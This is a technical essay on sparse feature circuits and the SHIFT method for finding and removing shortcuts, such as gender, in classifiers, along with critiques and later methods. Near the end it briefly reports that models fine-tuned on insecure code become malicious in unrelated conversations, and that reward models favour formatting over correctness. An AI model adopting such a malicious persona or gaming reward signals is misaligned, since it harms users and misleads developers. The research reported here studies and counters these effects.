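To measure what a sparse feature does, Marks and colleagues first make it part of the model's computation. Wherever an SAE is available, they replace the activation x with the SAE's decomposition of it, including the error term ε, so the model's output does not change. The rest of the network now depends on each feature's activation f_i, a single number, so a researcher can change f_i and observe the effect, or compute a gradient with respect to it. Each sparse feature becomes a node of the circuit, and so does each error term, which is a whole vector.

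They did this for two language models. For Pythia-70M, they trained their own SAEs on the token embeddings and on several components of every layer. For Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with 16,384 directions each.

### Measuring the effect of a node

The importance of a node a is its indirect effect on some metric m, which is a number computed from the model's output. When the inputs come in pairs, the definition is

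$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x_{\text{clean}}, x_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

For example, let x_clean be "The teacher", x_patch be "The teachers", and m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The model is run on "The teacher", but with node a set to its value on "The teachers". If m rises from −2 to 1, the indirect effect is 3, so the model uses this node to choose between the two verbs.

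Biographies do not come in such pairs. For these, Marks and colleagues set the node to zero, and the indirect effect is simply the effect of ablating it:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)\big) - m(x)$$

For a classifier, m can be −log C(y|x), its loss on the correct label y. Suppose a sparse feature is active on "she", and ablating it lowers the probability of "nurse" for a female nurse from 0.9 to 0.6. The loss rises from 0.105 to 0.511, so the indirect effect is about 0.41.

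Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for each node, and there are far too many nodes. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many nodes there are. Its weakness is the one that Sundararajan and colleagues found in plain gradients, which is that the gradient can be zero even when the node matters. So there is also a more expensive estimate, which averages the gradient over N = 10 points between the two values:

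$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here α takes the values 0, 0.1, and so on up to 0.9. Suppose a sparse feature has an activation a of 4 and the metric is min(1, a), so that only the first unit of activation makes a difference. Ablating the sparse feature lowers the metric from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. The gradient at 4 is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect. The other method takes the gradient at ten activations, 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on up to 3.6. The gradient is 1 at the lowest three and 0 at the rest, so its average is 0.3 and the estimated effect is 0.3 × (0 − 4) = −1.2. This estimate is slightly too large in magnitude, but it would put the sparse feature in the circuit.

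Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was accurate for most of the network, but its estimates were too low in parts of the earliest layers. Averaging over ten points improved these estimates considerably, so they used averaging in their experiments.

### From scores to a circuit

Each sparse feature now has an estimated effect at every token of every biography. Marks and colleagues add up the effects over the tokens of each biography, average the sums over all biographies, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value (0.1 for the Pythia classifier).

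An edge gets a similar score. Let u be an earlier node, d a later one, and M the set of nodes between them. The weight of the edge from u to d is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(m; u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_{u,\,\text{stop}(M)}\, d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

where "stop(M)" means that the nodes in M stay fixed, so only the direct influence of u on d counts. Suppose ablating u changes it by −2, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d directly, and each unit of d lowers the loss by 0.3. The weight is then (−0.3) × 0.5 × (−2) = 0.3, meaning that the loss would rise by 0.3 through this connection alone. The edge threshold for the Pythia classifier was 0.01.

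Edges are useful for understanding how a model handles grammar. In "The girl that the teacher sees has", the verb "has" must agree with "girl", not "teacher". In the circuit for such sentences, some sparse features detect whether the subject is singular, some detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and some favour a singular or plural verb. The edges show how information about the subject reaches the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb.

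### Attribution under another name

This is an attribution method. With a patch value of zero, attribution patching is gradient × input with the sign reversed, computed for a unit inside the network instead of a word or pixel. The estimate that takes more compute is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Sparse feature circuits and attribution maps are therefore more similar than they look, and the gain must come mainly from the choice of units.

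A sparse feature is the same direction in every input, so an investigator can average its scores over thousands of examples and get one list of scored features for the whole classifier, instead of one attribution map per example. Averaging a pixel's scores makes little sense, because a pixel in the corner of an X-ray may show a tag in one image and nothing in the next. A single sparse feature can also cover many words, such as women's first names, that would each get their own score in an attribution map. The investigator can check a high score by ablating the sparse feature and running the model again.

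But a high score shows only that the model uses a unit. The reader still has to judge whether the model should use it, as with a bright patch on an attribution map.

Marks and colleagues tested how much of a model's behaviour such circuits capture on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. Their measure, faithfulness, is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where m(M) is the average metric for the whole model, m(∅) is the average with every node set to its mean, and m(C) is the average when only the nodes in circuit C keep their real values. If these are 4, 0 and 3, the faithfulness is 0.75. About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, compared with around 1,500 neurons for half of it. Gemma took about 500 nodes or 50,000 neurons.

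These comparisons somewhat overstate the advantage of sparse features, as the researchers acknowledge, because one error node can contain as much information as hundreds of neurons. Removing the error nodes from the main stream of activations severely disrupted both models. The test also ignored the first third of each circuit, since the earliest nodes respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences. The circuits that people read were smaller. The one for relative clauses in Pythia had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it left most of the behaviour unexplained.

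Ablating a few nodes of a sparse feature circuit destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the error terms left in place. Doing the same damage by ablating neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. If a shortcut also depends on a few sparse features, ablating them should remove it.

### A classifier that mostly reads gender

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that labels each biography with the person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues made two sets using only the biographies of professors and nurses. The ambiguous set contains male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can get every training example right from gender alone. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. SHIFT may use only the ambiguous set, and the balanced set is for testing.

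This is deliberately a worst case, because most methods for removing shortcuts need some labelled examples in which the shortcut fails. Marks and colleagues argue that such examples may be unavailable for an important kind of language model. If people train a model by rewarding answers they approve of, and they only check easy questions, then whether an answer is correct and whether people will approve of it may predict the reward equally well.

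The classifier is a linear probe trained on the language model's activations at one layer, averaged over all the tokens in each biography. In Pythia, the researchers chose the second-to-last layer because it worked best on held-out ambiguous data. In Gemma, many layers worked equally well, so they chose the one whose classifier generalised worst to the balanced set, layer 22. They say they did this to leave plenty of room for improvement. This choice makes the gain from SHIFT look larger than it would at a typical layer, but it doesn't help SHIFT reach a high final accuracy.

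On the balanced set, the original Pythia classifier's answers matched the profession 61.9% of the time and the gender 87.4% of the time. These two figures also reveal how it treated people who fit the training pattern and people who did not. Let s be its accuracy on the groups seen in training (male professors and female nurses), and let u be its accuracy on the unseen groups (female professors and male nurses). Its answer matches the person's gender when it is right about a seen group or wrong about an unseen one. With equal groups, its profession accuracy P and gender accuracy G are therefore

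$$P = \frac{s + u}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{s + (1 - u)}{2}$$

so s = P + G − ½ and u = P − G + ½. For Pythia, s is 99.3% and u is 24.5%. The classifier was nearly perfect on the kinds of people in its training data and wrong about three quarters of the others. A test set drawn from the ambiguous data would have shown only the 99.3%.

### Reading the list and switching things off

SHIFT consists of four steps:

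1. Compute the circuit that explains the classifier's accuracy on its own training data.
2. Inspect every sparse feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate those judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data, in case the ablations damaged it.

None of these steps requires the circuit's edges. A person judges the sparse features one at a time, so SHIFT needs only a list of the features in the circuit.

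The list had 67 sparse features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. Marks and colleagues looked each one up on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages on which a sparse feature is most active and the output words it directly promotes. They judged 55 of Pythia's features and 43 of Gemma's irrelevant. Many of Pythia's detect gendered pronouns or names. Among the few about professions, one responds to words about nursing and another to passages about science and academia.

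The list contains so many pronouns and names that an engineer who had never thought about gender would probably suspect the shortcut after reading ten entries. This is an advantage over the attribution maps in the dog study, where even participants who had heard about shortcuts could make little use of a bright patch. The sparse features on this list were also unusually easy to understand. The raters gave the 30 most influential ones an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen sparse features and 36.0 for the most influential neurons.

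Marks and colleagues also trained a classifier without the shortcut, on the balanced set, but they give no circuit for it, though comparing the two circuits would have been easy. If that circuit also contained a dozen sparse features for pronouns, finding them in the circuit of the classifier with the shortcut would be weaker evidence of a problem. This kind of false alarm seems less likely than with attribution maps, because a node enters the circuit only if ablating it is estimated to change the classifier's loss.

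### What the ablations achieved

The researchers compared SHIFT with several alternatives. "Random" ablates as many sparse features as SHIFT does, but chooses them at random. The two skylines use the balanced set, which SHIFT does not. The feature skyline ablates the 55 or 43 sparse features from the circuit that contribute most to gender accuracy, and the neuron skyline does the same with neurons. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set. Concept bottleneck probing (CBP) is a competing method described below.

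All figures are percentages on balanced data. A gender accuracy of 50% means that the answers are unrelated to gender.

| Method | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4 | 18.2 | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 |
| Random | 24.4 | 18.0 | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 50.0 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
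| SHIFT + retraining | 89.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| CBP | 67.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 |
| Feature skyline | 62.9 | 56.7 | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 41.5 | 5.6 | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 |
| Oracle | 91.9 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matches the oracle on both models, although it never used a labelled example of a male nurse or a female professor. Retraining also tests how well the ablations removed gender information, because it reuses the ambiguous set, where gender still predicts every label. If much usable information about gender had remained, the new classifier would probably have learned to rely on it, but gender accuracy stayed at about 52%.

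Without retraining, the worst-group accuracy on Gemma is only 50.0%, probably because the classifier now classifies nearly everyone in one profession correctly and far fewer people in the other, whatever their gender. By the formulas above, the profession and gender figures for Gemma give an accuracy of 77.5% on the seen groups and 74.5% on the unseen ones, so whether a group fits the training pattern hardly matters any more. The group at 50.0% must be unseen, since otherwise the other seen group would need an accuracy of 105%. The other unseen group, which belongs to the other profession, is then at about 99%.

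That could easily happen if the ablated sparse features had supplied much of the evidence for one profession. Removing them would shift every score in the same direction but leave the classifier's cutoff unchanged. Retraining can move the cutoff, which would explain why worst-group accuracy jumps to 92.9%. Step 4 may be optional in principle, but on Gemma the repaired classifier is not much use without it.

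(The columns don't fit together perfectly. For Pythia's feature skyline, the same arithmetic would put one group at 105.5%, so the researchers may have measured worst-group accuracy on a different sample.)

### How much did the human judgement add?

Marks and colleagues conclude that SHIFT depends on choosing the right sparse features, and that their own choices were optimal or nearly optimal. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

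Ablating random sparse features had almost no effect, but this is a very weak control because the researchers presumably drew the features from the full dictionaries, where most are rarely active. In Pythia's SAEs, only 12% to 45% of features were active even once in a batch of 512 tokens. The control therefore shows only that ablating 55 mostly inactive features has little effect, which is unsurprising.

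A better control would remove sparse features chosen at random from the list. Removing 55 of Pythia's 67 this way would delete, on average, about 45 of the irrelevant features and about 10 of the 12 relevant ones. Removing all 67 and retraining would be even more informative. The human judge kept only three of Gemma's 46 sparse features, so SHIFT deleted nearly the whole list. The retrained classifier still reached 95.0%, which suggests that it had plenty of information about professions from outside the list. If deleting all 46 worked as well, the human judge would have contributed almost nothing to the repair, although they would still have identified the shortcut.

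The feature skyline is not a true upper limit either. It picks sparse features by their contribution to gender accuracy, regardless of whether they also help to recognise a profession. A person who keeps the nursing feature can do better, and SHIFT did so on Pythia's worst group (76.0% against 62.9%). On Gemma, the skyline did better (56.7% against 50.0%). The paper gives no retrained version of the skyline, so it is unclear whether this difference would remain after step 4.

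The comparison with neurons is more convincing, though not entirely fair. Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced set to choose which neurons to remove, the results were poor, and on Gemma accuracy for the worst group fell from 18.2% to 5.6%. They explain that the neurons most involved in recognising gender are also useful for recognising professions. But 43 neurons may also be too few. In the grammar tests, a neuron circuit needed at least fifteen times as many units as a sparse feature circuit to explain a similar share of a model's performance, so removing 43 neurons is a much smaller intervention than removing 43 features.

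### Twenty keywords instead of a circuit

Concept bottleneck probing specifies what the classifier may use, rather than what it should ignore. Marks and colleagues adapted it from work on medical images and chose 20 keywords for the task. Ten are about health care, including "nurse", "triage" and "surgery", and ten are about universities, including "tenure", "dissertation" and "sabbatical".

For each keyword, they took the language model's activation on its last token and subtracted the average over all 20 keywords. Without the subtraction, the vectors were too similar to be of much use. If c_i is the resulting vector for keyword i, and x is the averaged activation for a biography, the biography's score for that keyword is

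$$z_i = \frac{x \cdot c_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between them. A linear classifier trained on the ambiguous set then sees only these 20 scores. A biography full of clinics and patients should score high on the health keywords whether it says "he" or "she".

CBP reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Gemma, far above the 50.0% of SHIFT without retraining. That comparison is slightly unfair to SHIFT, because CBP trains its classifier after restricting the information, while SHIFT without retraining keeps its original classifier. Against retrained SHIFT, CBP is 6.2 points behind on Gemma and 21.3 points behind on Pythia. It also removed less of the gender signal on Pythia (60.1%), perhaps because a small model's vector for "nurse" is close to its vectors for women.

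Still, CBP needs no SAE, and nobody has to read 67 descriptions. Its user must know which words belong to the task but doesn't need to know about the shortcut. For someone who only wants a fairer classifier, 20 keywords may be the better choice, and critics have since reported that deleting gendered words from the biographies is also enough. But the circuit shows what the old classifier was doing wrong, which CBP does not, and that could justify the extra work for an engineer who must decide whether the hospital's other models have the same fault.

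It also isn't obvious how to apply CBP to other tasks. Words associated with nursing and academia are easy to list. A radiologist might find it much harder to list 20 concepts that together capture arthritis, and the classifier couldn't use any real sign of the disease that she left out.

### Did anyone need to know about gender?

Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT removes unintended signals "even without knowing what the signals are ahead of time". They make this claim in the preprint's introduction and much the same point on the project's website. The conference version's introduction claims only that SHIFT works without data that isolate the signals, but its section on SHIFT keeps the stronger wording.

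The claim is correct as a description of the procedure. The procedure requires only the classifier, its training data, the SAEs and a reader who understands the task, so nobody has to name the shortcut beforehand.

In the experiment, the people who removed gender from the classifier knew they were looking for it, because the researchers had built the ambiguous set so that gender would predict the label and then judged for themselves which features were irrelevant to a profession ("we judge"). They don't state, in the main text or the appendices, how many people made these judgements, whether they worked independently, or whether anyone was blinded. Outside raters scored how interpretable sparse features were, but nobody asked them which ones were irrelevant to a profession.

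Knowing that gender was the shortcut probably made no difference for most of the list. Anyone asked about professions would be suspicious of a sparse feature that is active on "she". The knowledge could have mattered for doubtful cases, such as a sparse feature that responds to words about caring for children. Someone who knows that gender is the shortcut will tend to delete it, while someone who doesn't may take it for a sign of paediatric nursing and keep it. A blinded reader might have kept 20 sparse features for Pythia instead of 12, and the results might have been worse.

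A proper test would need few resources: train several classifiers, some with a gender shortcut, some with a different one and some with none, and show their circuits to people who have been told only the task. Researchers could measure detection by how well these people tell the classifiers apart, and naming from their descriptions. Adebayo and colleagues' comparison of blinded and informed users already provides a design to follow. Later benchmarks have automated SHIFT to score SAEs, which is useful for other purposes but doesn't test human readers.

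The general text behind the SAEs also gave the readers some help. Marks and colleagues emphasise that they used no additional labelled data and no additional unlabelled biographies. But they trained Pythia's SAEs on a large, varied collection of text, and they also interpreted the sparse features using passages from a large text corpus. In such text, "she" refers to all sorts of people, whereas in the ambiguous set every "she" is a nurse, so the general text lets a reader see that a sparse feature for "she" has nothing to do with nursing.

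This variety may also be why gender and profession had separate sparse features. As in the earlier example of the activation (3, 4), an SAE can lower its penalty by using a single direction for things that always occur together. Suppose an engineer trained an SAE on knee X-rays in which every Grade 2 knee had the hospital's tag, and the tag appeared nowhere else. The SAE might well learn one direction for "tag and Grade 2 joint". Keeping that sparse feature would then do harm, and so would ablating it. The engineer would need more varied X-rays, but they would not have to be labelled.

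The paper's better evidence on unanticipated mechanisms comes from an experiment without a classifier. Marks and colleagues grouped passages of ordinary text by what happens inside Pythia as it predicts the next word, then automatically computed a circuit for each group. This produced thousands of circuits for behaviours that nobody had specified. In one group, the next word was always "to". Its circuit revealed two separate mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly ("asked to") and one for verbs that take an object first ("direct the user to"). The researchers didn't need to suspect either mechanism beforehand. But both are harmless habits of grammar, and the researchers call the evaluation of such groups an open problem. It is still unclear whether anyone would notice a shortcut among thousands of unlabelled circuits.

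### What SHIFT cannot reach

SHIFT requires SAEs for the model being studied, and training them takes a lot of compute. Each of Pythia's SAEs was trained on about two billion tokens, even though Pythia is a tiny model. The SAEs only have to be trained once per model. Someone else may already have trained them for a popular open model, as with Gemma, but a hospital's own X-ray network is unlikely to have any.

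The error terms are a second gap, because SHIFT leaves them in place. Gemma also has sparse features that are active mainly on the marker at the start of every text. These can have large effects on the output but are very hard to interpret, so Marks and colleagues did not inspect or ablate them. A shortcut could survive in either the error terms or these features. Little of it seems to have survived here, since retraining on the ambiguous set did not bring it back. But the researchers retrained only the linear classifier, not the language model beneath it. Training the whole network on the same data would give it many more ways to recover gender from what the ablations left behind.

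Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labelling sparse features is qualitative and that labels may differ between annotators and between tasks, but they don't measure how much. Two careful readers would probably agree on most of the labels for features related to pronouns and professions. If a classifier relied on what sounds correct instead of what is correct, they might disagree about nearly every feature, and SHIFT has no step for deciding who is right.

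## Whether simpler methods remove the same shortcuts, and tests on harder tasks

Deleting the word "she" is simpler than ablating a sparse feature that is active on it. Critics of the profession experiment tried deleting words like this, and their classifier was about as accurate as the one SHIFT had repaired. They conclude that the biographies are too easy a test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. In later tests on larger models and harder tasks, ablating sparse features removed some shortcuts, but simpler methods often worked just as well. In most of these tests, the investigators knew beforehand what they wanted to remove.

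### Ten sparse features that detect single words

Ten of the 55 sparse features that SHIFT ablated in Pythia-70M belong to the SAE on the token embeddings. An embedding represents a token before the network adds any information from other tokens, so these ten features can respond only to individual tokens such as "she". The critics ablated only these ten, and then only the other 45. The results of these ablations do not include retraining.

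| Sparse features ablated | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| The 10 at the embeddings | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The 45 elsewhere | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |

Ablating the ten embedding features alone provides 47.9 of the 51.6 points that SHIFT added to worst-group accuracy, so most of the improvement came from making the classifier ignore certain words. Ablating only the other 45 features also raises profession accuracy by more than 20 points. Many of these are probably later stages of the process that starts with the embedding features, in which case ablating either set interrupts it.

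The critics then deleted pronouns and gendered honorifics from the ambiguous biographies and trained a new probe on layer 1 of Pythia, without using an SAE. The probe reached 93.7% profession accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. When they trained on the averaged embeddings of a different language model, without running the rest of the network, accuracy was 92.7%.

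SHIFT still did better than word deletion at the layer where Marks and colleagues had placed their classifier, where deletion gave only 86.5%. Deletion left first names and words like "mother" in the text, and a deeper layer may have computed the person's gender from them. Someone with only the ambiguous set might not have known to choose layer 1, since a classifier that relies on gender scores very well on that set at any layer.

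Deleting gendered words also requires knowing that gender is the shortcut, so the result seriously challenges SHIFT as a way to remove this shortcut, but not as a way to find it. The critics would like to see SHIFT tested on concepts that are harder to separate, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it flatters the user, and say it should beat word deletion and linear probes by enough to justify training SAEs.

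### Would attribution have found the pronouns?

If single words carry the shortcut, attribution scores for words should be able to reveal it too. This is easiest to see for the classifier on averaged embeddings. Let e_t be the embedding of token t in a biography of T tokens, and let w and b be the classifier's weights and offset. Its score is

$$s = w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\Big) + b = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{w\cdot e_t}{T} + b$$

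Each token adds exactly w·e_t/T, whatever the other tokens are. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros both give this value, so the methods that disagreed so much on BERT would agree here. An investigator could sort the whole vocabulary by w·e_t. If the classifier relied on pronouns, "she" and "her" should be near one end of the list, where the investigator could find them without first suspecting gender.

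Pythia's layers mix information between tokens, so the original classifier's scores do not add up this simply. But ablating features that respond to single tokens removed most of the shortcut, which suggests that word scores averaged over thousands of biographies would also have ranked the pronouns near the top. No published experiment on Bias in Bios appears to have compared such scores with SHIFT, and the planted-word tests give reason for caution, since the best method for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM. An SAE might also give a shorter list, since it can group words such as first names into one feature.

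### SHIFT on a larger model

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran SHIFT on Gemma-2-9B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They compared it with their own method, CircuitLasso, which replaces the gradient-based estimates of each feature's effect with a regression. For the vector z of sparse features at one layer and the label y, it finds the coefficients a that minimise

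$$\mathcal{L}(y,\, a\cdot z) + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

where the first term is the prediction error and the second is the same kind of penalty as in SAE training, which pushes most coefficients to zero. A person then reads the features with the largest coefficients and zeroes those related to gender. Selecting the features took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent reading.

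These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, in percent. Sparse probing is another method that selects a few sparse features for a linear classifier.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT + retraining | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso + retraining | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 94.7 | 50.0 | 91.5 |
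| Sparse probing | 95.0 | 50.5 | 91.0 |
| Oracle | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 |

SHIFT works on the larger model, but so does everything else. Concept bottleneck probing, the method that uses 20 keywords and no SAE, had been 21 points behind retrained SHIFT on Pythia's worst group. In Yin and colleagues' results it is 5.6 points behind on Gemma-2-2B and 1.2 points ahead on Gemma-2-9B. Its poor result on Pythia was therefore probably due to the small model's crude representation of the keywords. (The Pythia results for SHIFT match the original paper to the decimal, so they are presumably copied from it and not an independent repetition.)

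A large coefficient in CircuitLasso means a sparse feature helps predict the label in the training data, but it doesn't necessarily mean the classifier uses that feature. The difference hardly matters here because the classifier is itself a linear model trained on those labels. For a deep network, researchers would still need to ablate the feature to check whether the network uses it.

### Having a language model guess the shortcut

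Deleting words or listing keywords requires a person to think about the task, but a language model can do some of that thinking. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. They tested it mainly on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has four steps:

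1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, for example by checking the second sentence for a negation.
2. After removing duplicates and faulty code, a program runs the rules on the training data. It keeps those that are clearly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
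3. The program checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples where the cue is present but the label is different.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the cue while keeping the correct answer the same, and a second language model checks the edits. The cue counts as verified if its removal lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label significantly and by more than a small threshold.

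The association in step 2 is an odds ratio. The reported figures imply that in a balanced sample of 1,000 contradictions and 2,000 other pairs, about 316 of the contradictions and 280 of the others have a negation in the second sentence. The odds of a contradiction are 316/280 with a negation and 684/1,720 without one. This gives an odds ratio of about 2.8, close to the reported 2.86.

The language model proposed 625 patterns for MNLI, and Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten with the best scores. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, used six. One of the three patterns that only BERT used is "there", "is" or a similar word in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second. Examining the MNLI training data would not have shown this difference, because both models were trained on the same examples.

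The rule that failed on both models has the highest odds ratio, 10.01. It applies when the first sentence has a word like "always" and the second has a word like "never". The researchers take its failure as proof that a strong association in the data need not affect the model. But removing the cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some verified rules. The rule applies to only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

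The rules can then sort the training data into groups for repairing the model, without anyone labelling the cues by hand. HANS is a test set designed to catch models that assume one sentence follows from another because the two share words. The best repair raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4%, barely above chance, to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, retraining only the last layer on balanced groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%.

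Much of this gain doesn't depend on the language model. With the same repair and statistical checks, a simple search for words associated with toxicity gave 68.2%. Under another repair method, simple word statistics beat UNMASK, 69.3% to 66.0%. However, the ten words from the word statistics were all insults, while UNMASK's rules included words for six of the eight demographic groups labelled in the dataset.

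UNMASK also found insults, and its rule for words like "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. It is debatable whether this rule describes a shortcut, because an insult is surely part of what makes a comment toxic, and the edits may have removed some of the toxicity along with the word. Each edit could also remove several cues at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of any one cue. A sentiment test was more reassuring, because the edits verified none of the 13 rules about words like "brilliant" or "awful" that had enough examples to test.

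The search can propose only shortcuts that can be written as short rules about the text. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic, style and other semantic cues as examples of what it would miss. It did find shared words and negation in MNLI, but researchers have written about those shortcuts since at least 2018, and the language model's training data may well have included their papers. Finding these cues again is weaker evidence for the search than finding one that nobody had described.

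The repair would also fail on the ambiguous biographies, because it needs examples of every combination of cue and label, and these biographies include no male nurses or female professors. A rule for "she" could still lead to the right diagnosis, because an edit can change "she" to "he", but SHIFT would be better at repairing the classifier.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

SHIFT retrains only a linear classifier after the ablation. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests ablation under harder conditions. It keeps a concept ablated while the language model itself is in training. If v is a direction of length 1 that stands for the concept, each activation h becomes

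$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

so later layers receive nothing along v. For example, with v = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

Models trained to write insecure code sometimes become malicious in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as a shortcut. Every training example has the style of someone hiding a vulnerability, so the model learns that persona along with the task. They compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. One version of CAFT takes its directions from an SAE, and the other from principal component analysis (PCA), an old and much simpler technique that finds the directions in which the activations vary most.

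| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with an SAE | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The task here is writing insecure code, so a high value in the last column is good. The model scored 39.9% before fine-tuning. The SAE version removed less than half of the misalignment, while PCA removed nearly all of it but lowered the task score slightly more. The first column leaves out incoherent answers and starts at only 4.0%, so these differences are based on few answers. The results also come from researchers who were presenting a competing method.

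Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that CAFT requires somebody to identify the concept first. GRASP does not. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and extracts the strongest single pattern from the change in each weight matrix, in the form of two vectors u and v of length 1. It then discards this model and starts again, subtracting that pattern from every gradient g:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^{\top}\rangle\, uv^{\top}$$

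The model can keep what it had already learned about the persona, but it can't learn to rely on it more. This works if the shortcut is the same in every example while the task varies, and if the shortcut is more surprising to the original model than the task is. The researchers chose datasets where these conditions plausibly hold. In one, training on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit raised the probability of right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.397.

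GRASP is one of the few methods here that can remove a shortcut nobody has identified, but it doesn't show what it removed. It might also remove the pattern for profession instead of the shortcut. Telling nurses from professors is a much narrower task than writing code or giving financial advice, so profession could be the strongest pattern in the weights.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes fine-tuning ClinicalBERT to predict mortality while blocking sparse features related to artifacts in the data. This improved the model's predictions. Blocking the same number of features related to mortality, a control that the profession experiment lacked, made the predictions worse, so the choice of features mattered.

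### Formatting in reward models

Critics of the profession experiment suggested reward models as a more relevant test. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, any language model trained on its scores can learn it too. Many reward models give higher scores to well-formatted answers, even when the answers are wrong.

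Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, ablated sparse features for formatting in six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting (bold text, headings, lists) and one without. For each sparse feature, they computed how much more active it was on the formatted answer. They ranked the features by the average difference divided by its variance, after rescaling both, so that features with a more consistent response to formatting would rank higher. They then set the top ten features to zero whenever the model scored an answer.

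The test, RM-Bench, measures whether a model can pick the correct answer from two. The correct answer is better formatted than the incorrect one in the Easy part, worse formatted in the Hard part, and formatted the same way in the Normal part. The figures below are averages over the six models, calculated from their individual results.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
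| Ablating 10 sparse features | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

The ablation raised accuracy where formatting was misleading and lowered it where formatting had pointed to the right answer, as expected from removing a shortcut. But the gap between Normal and Hard fell only from 28 points to almost 20, so much of the bias probably remained. The method also raised the accuracy of a Gemma-based reward model on the Hard part from 39.1% to 44.8%.

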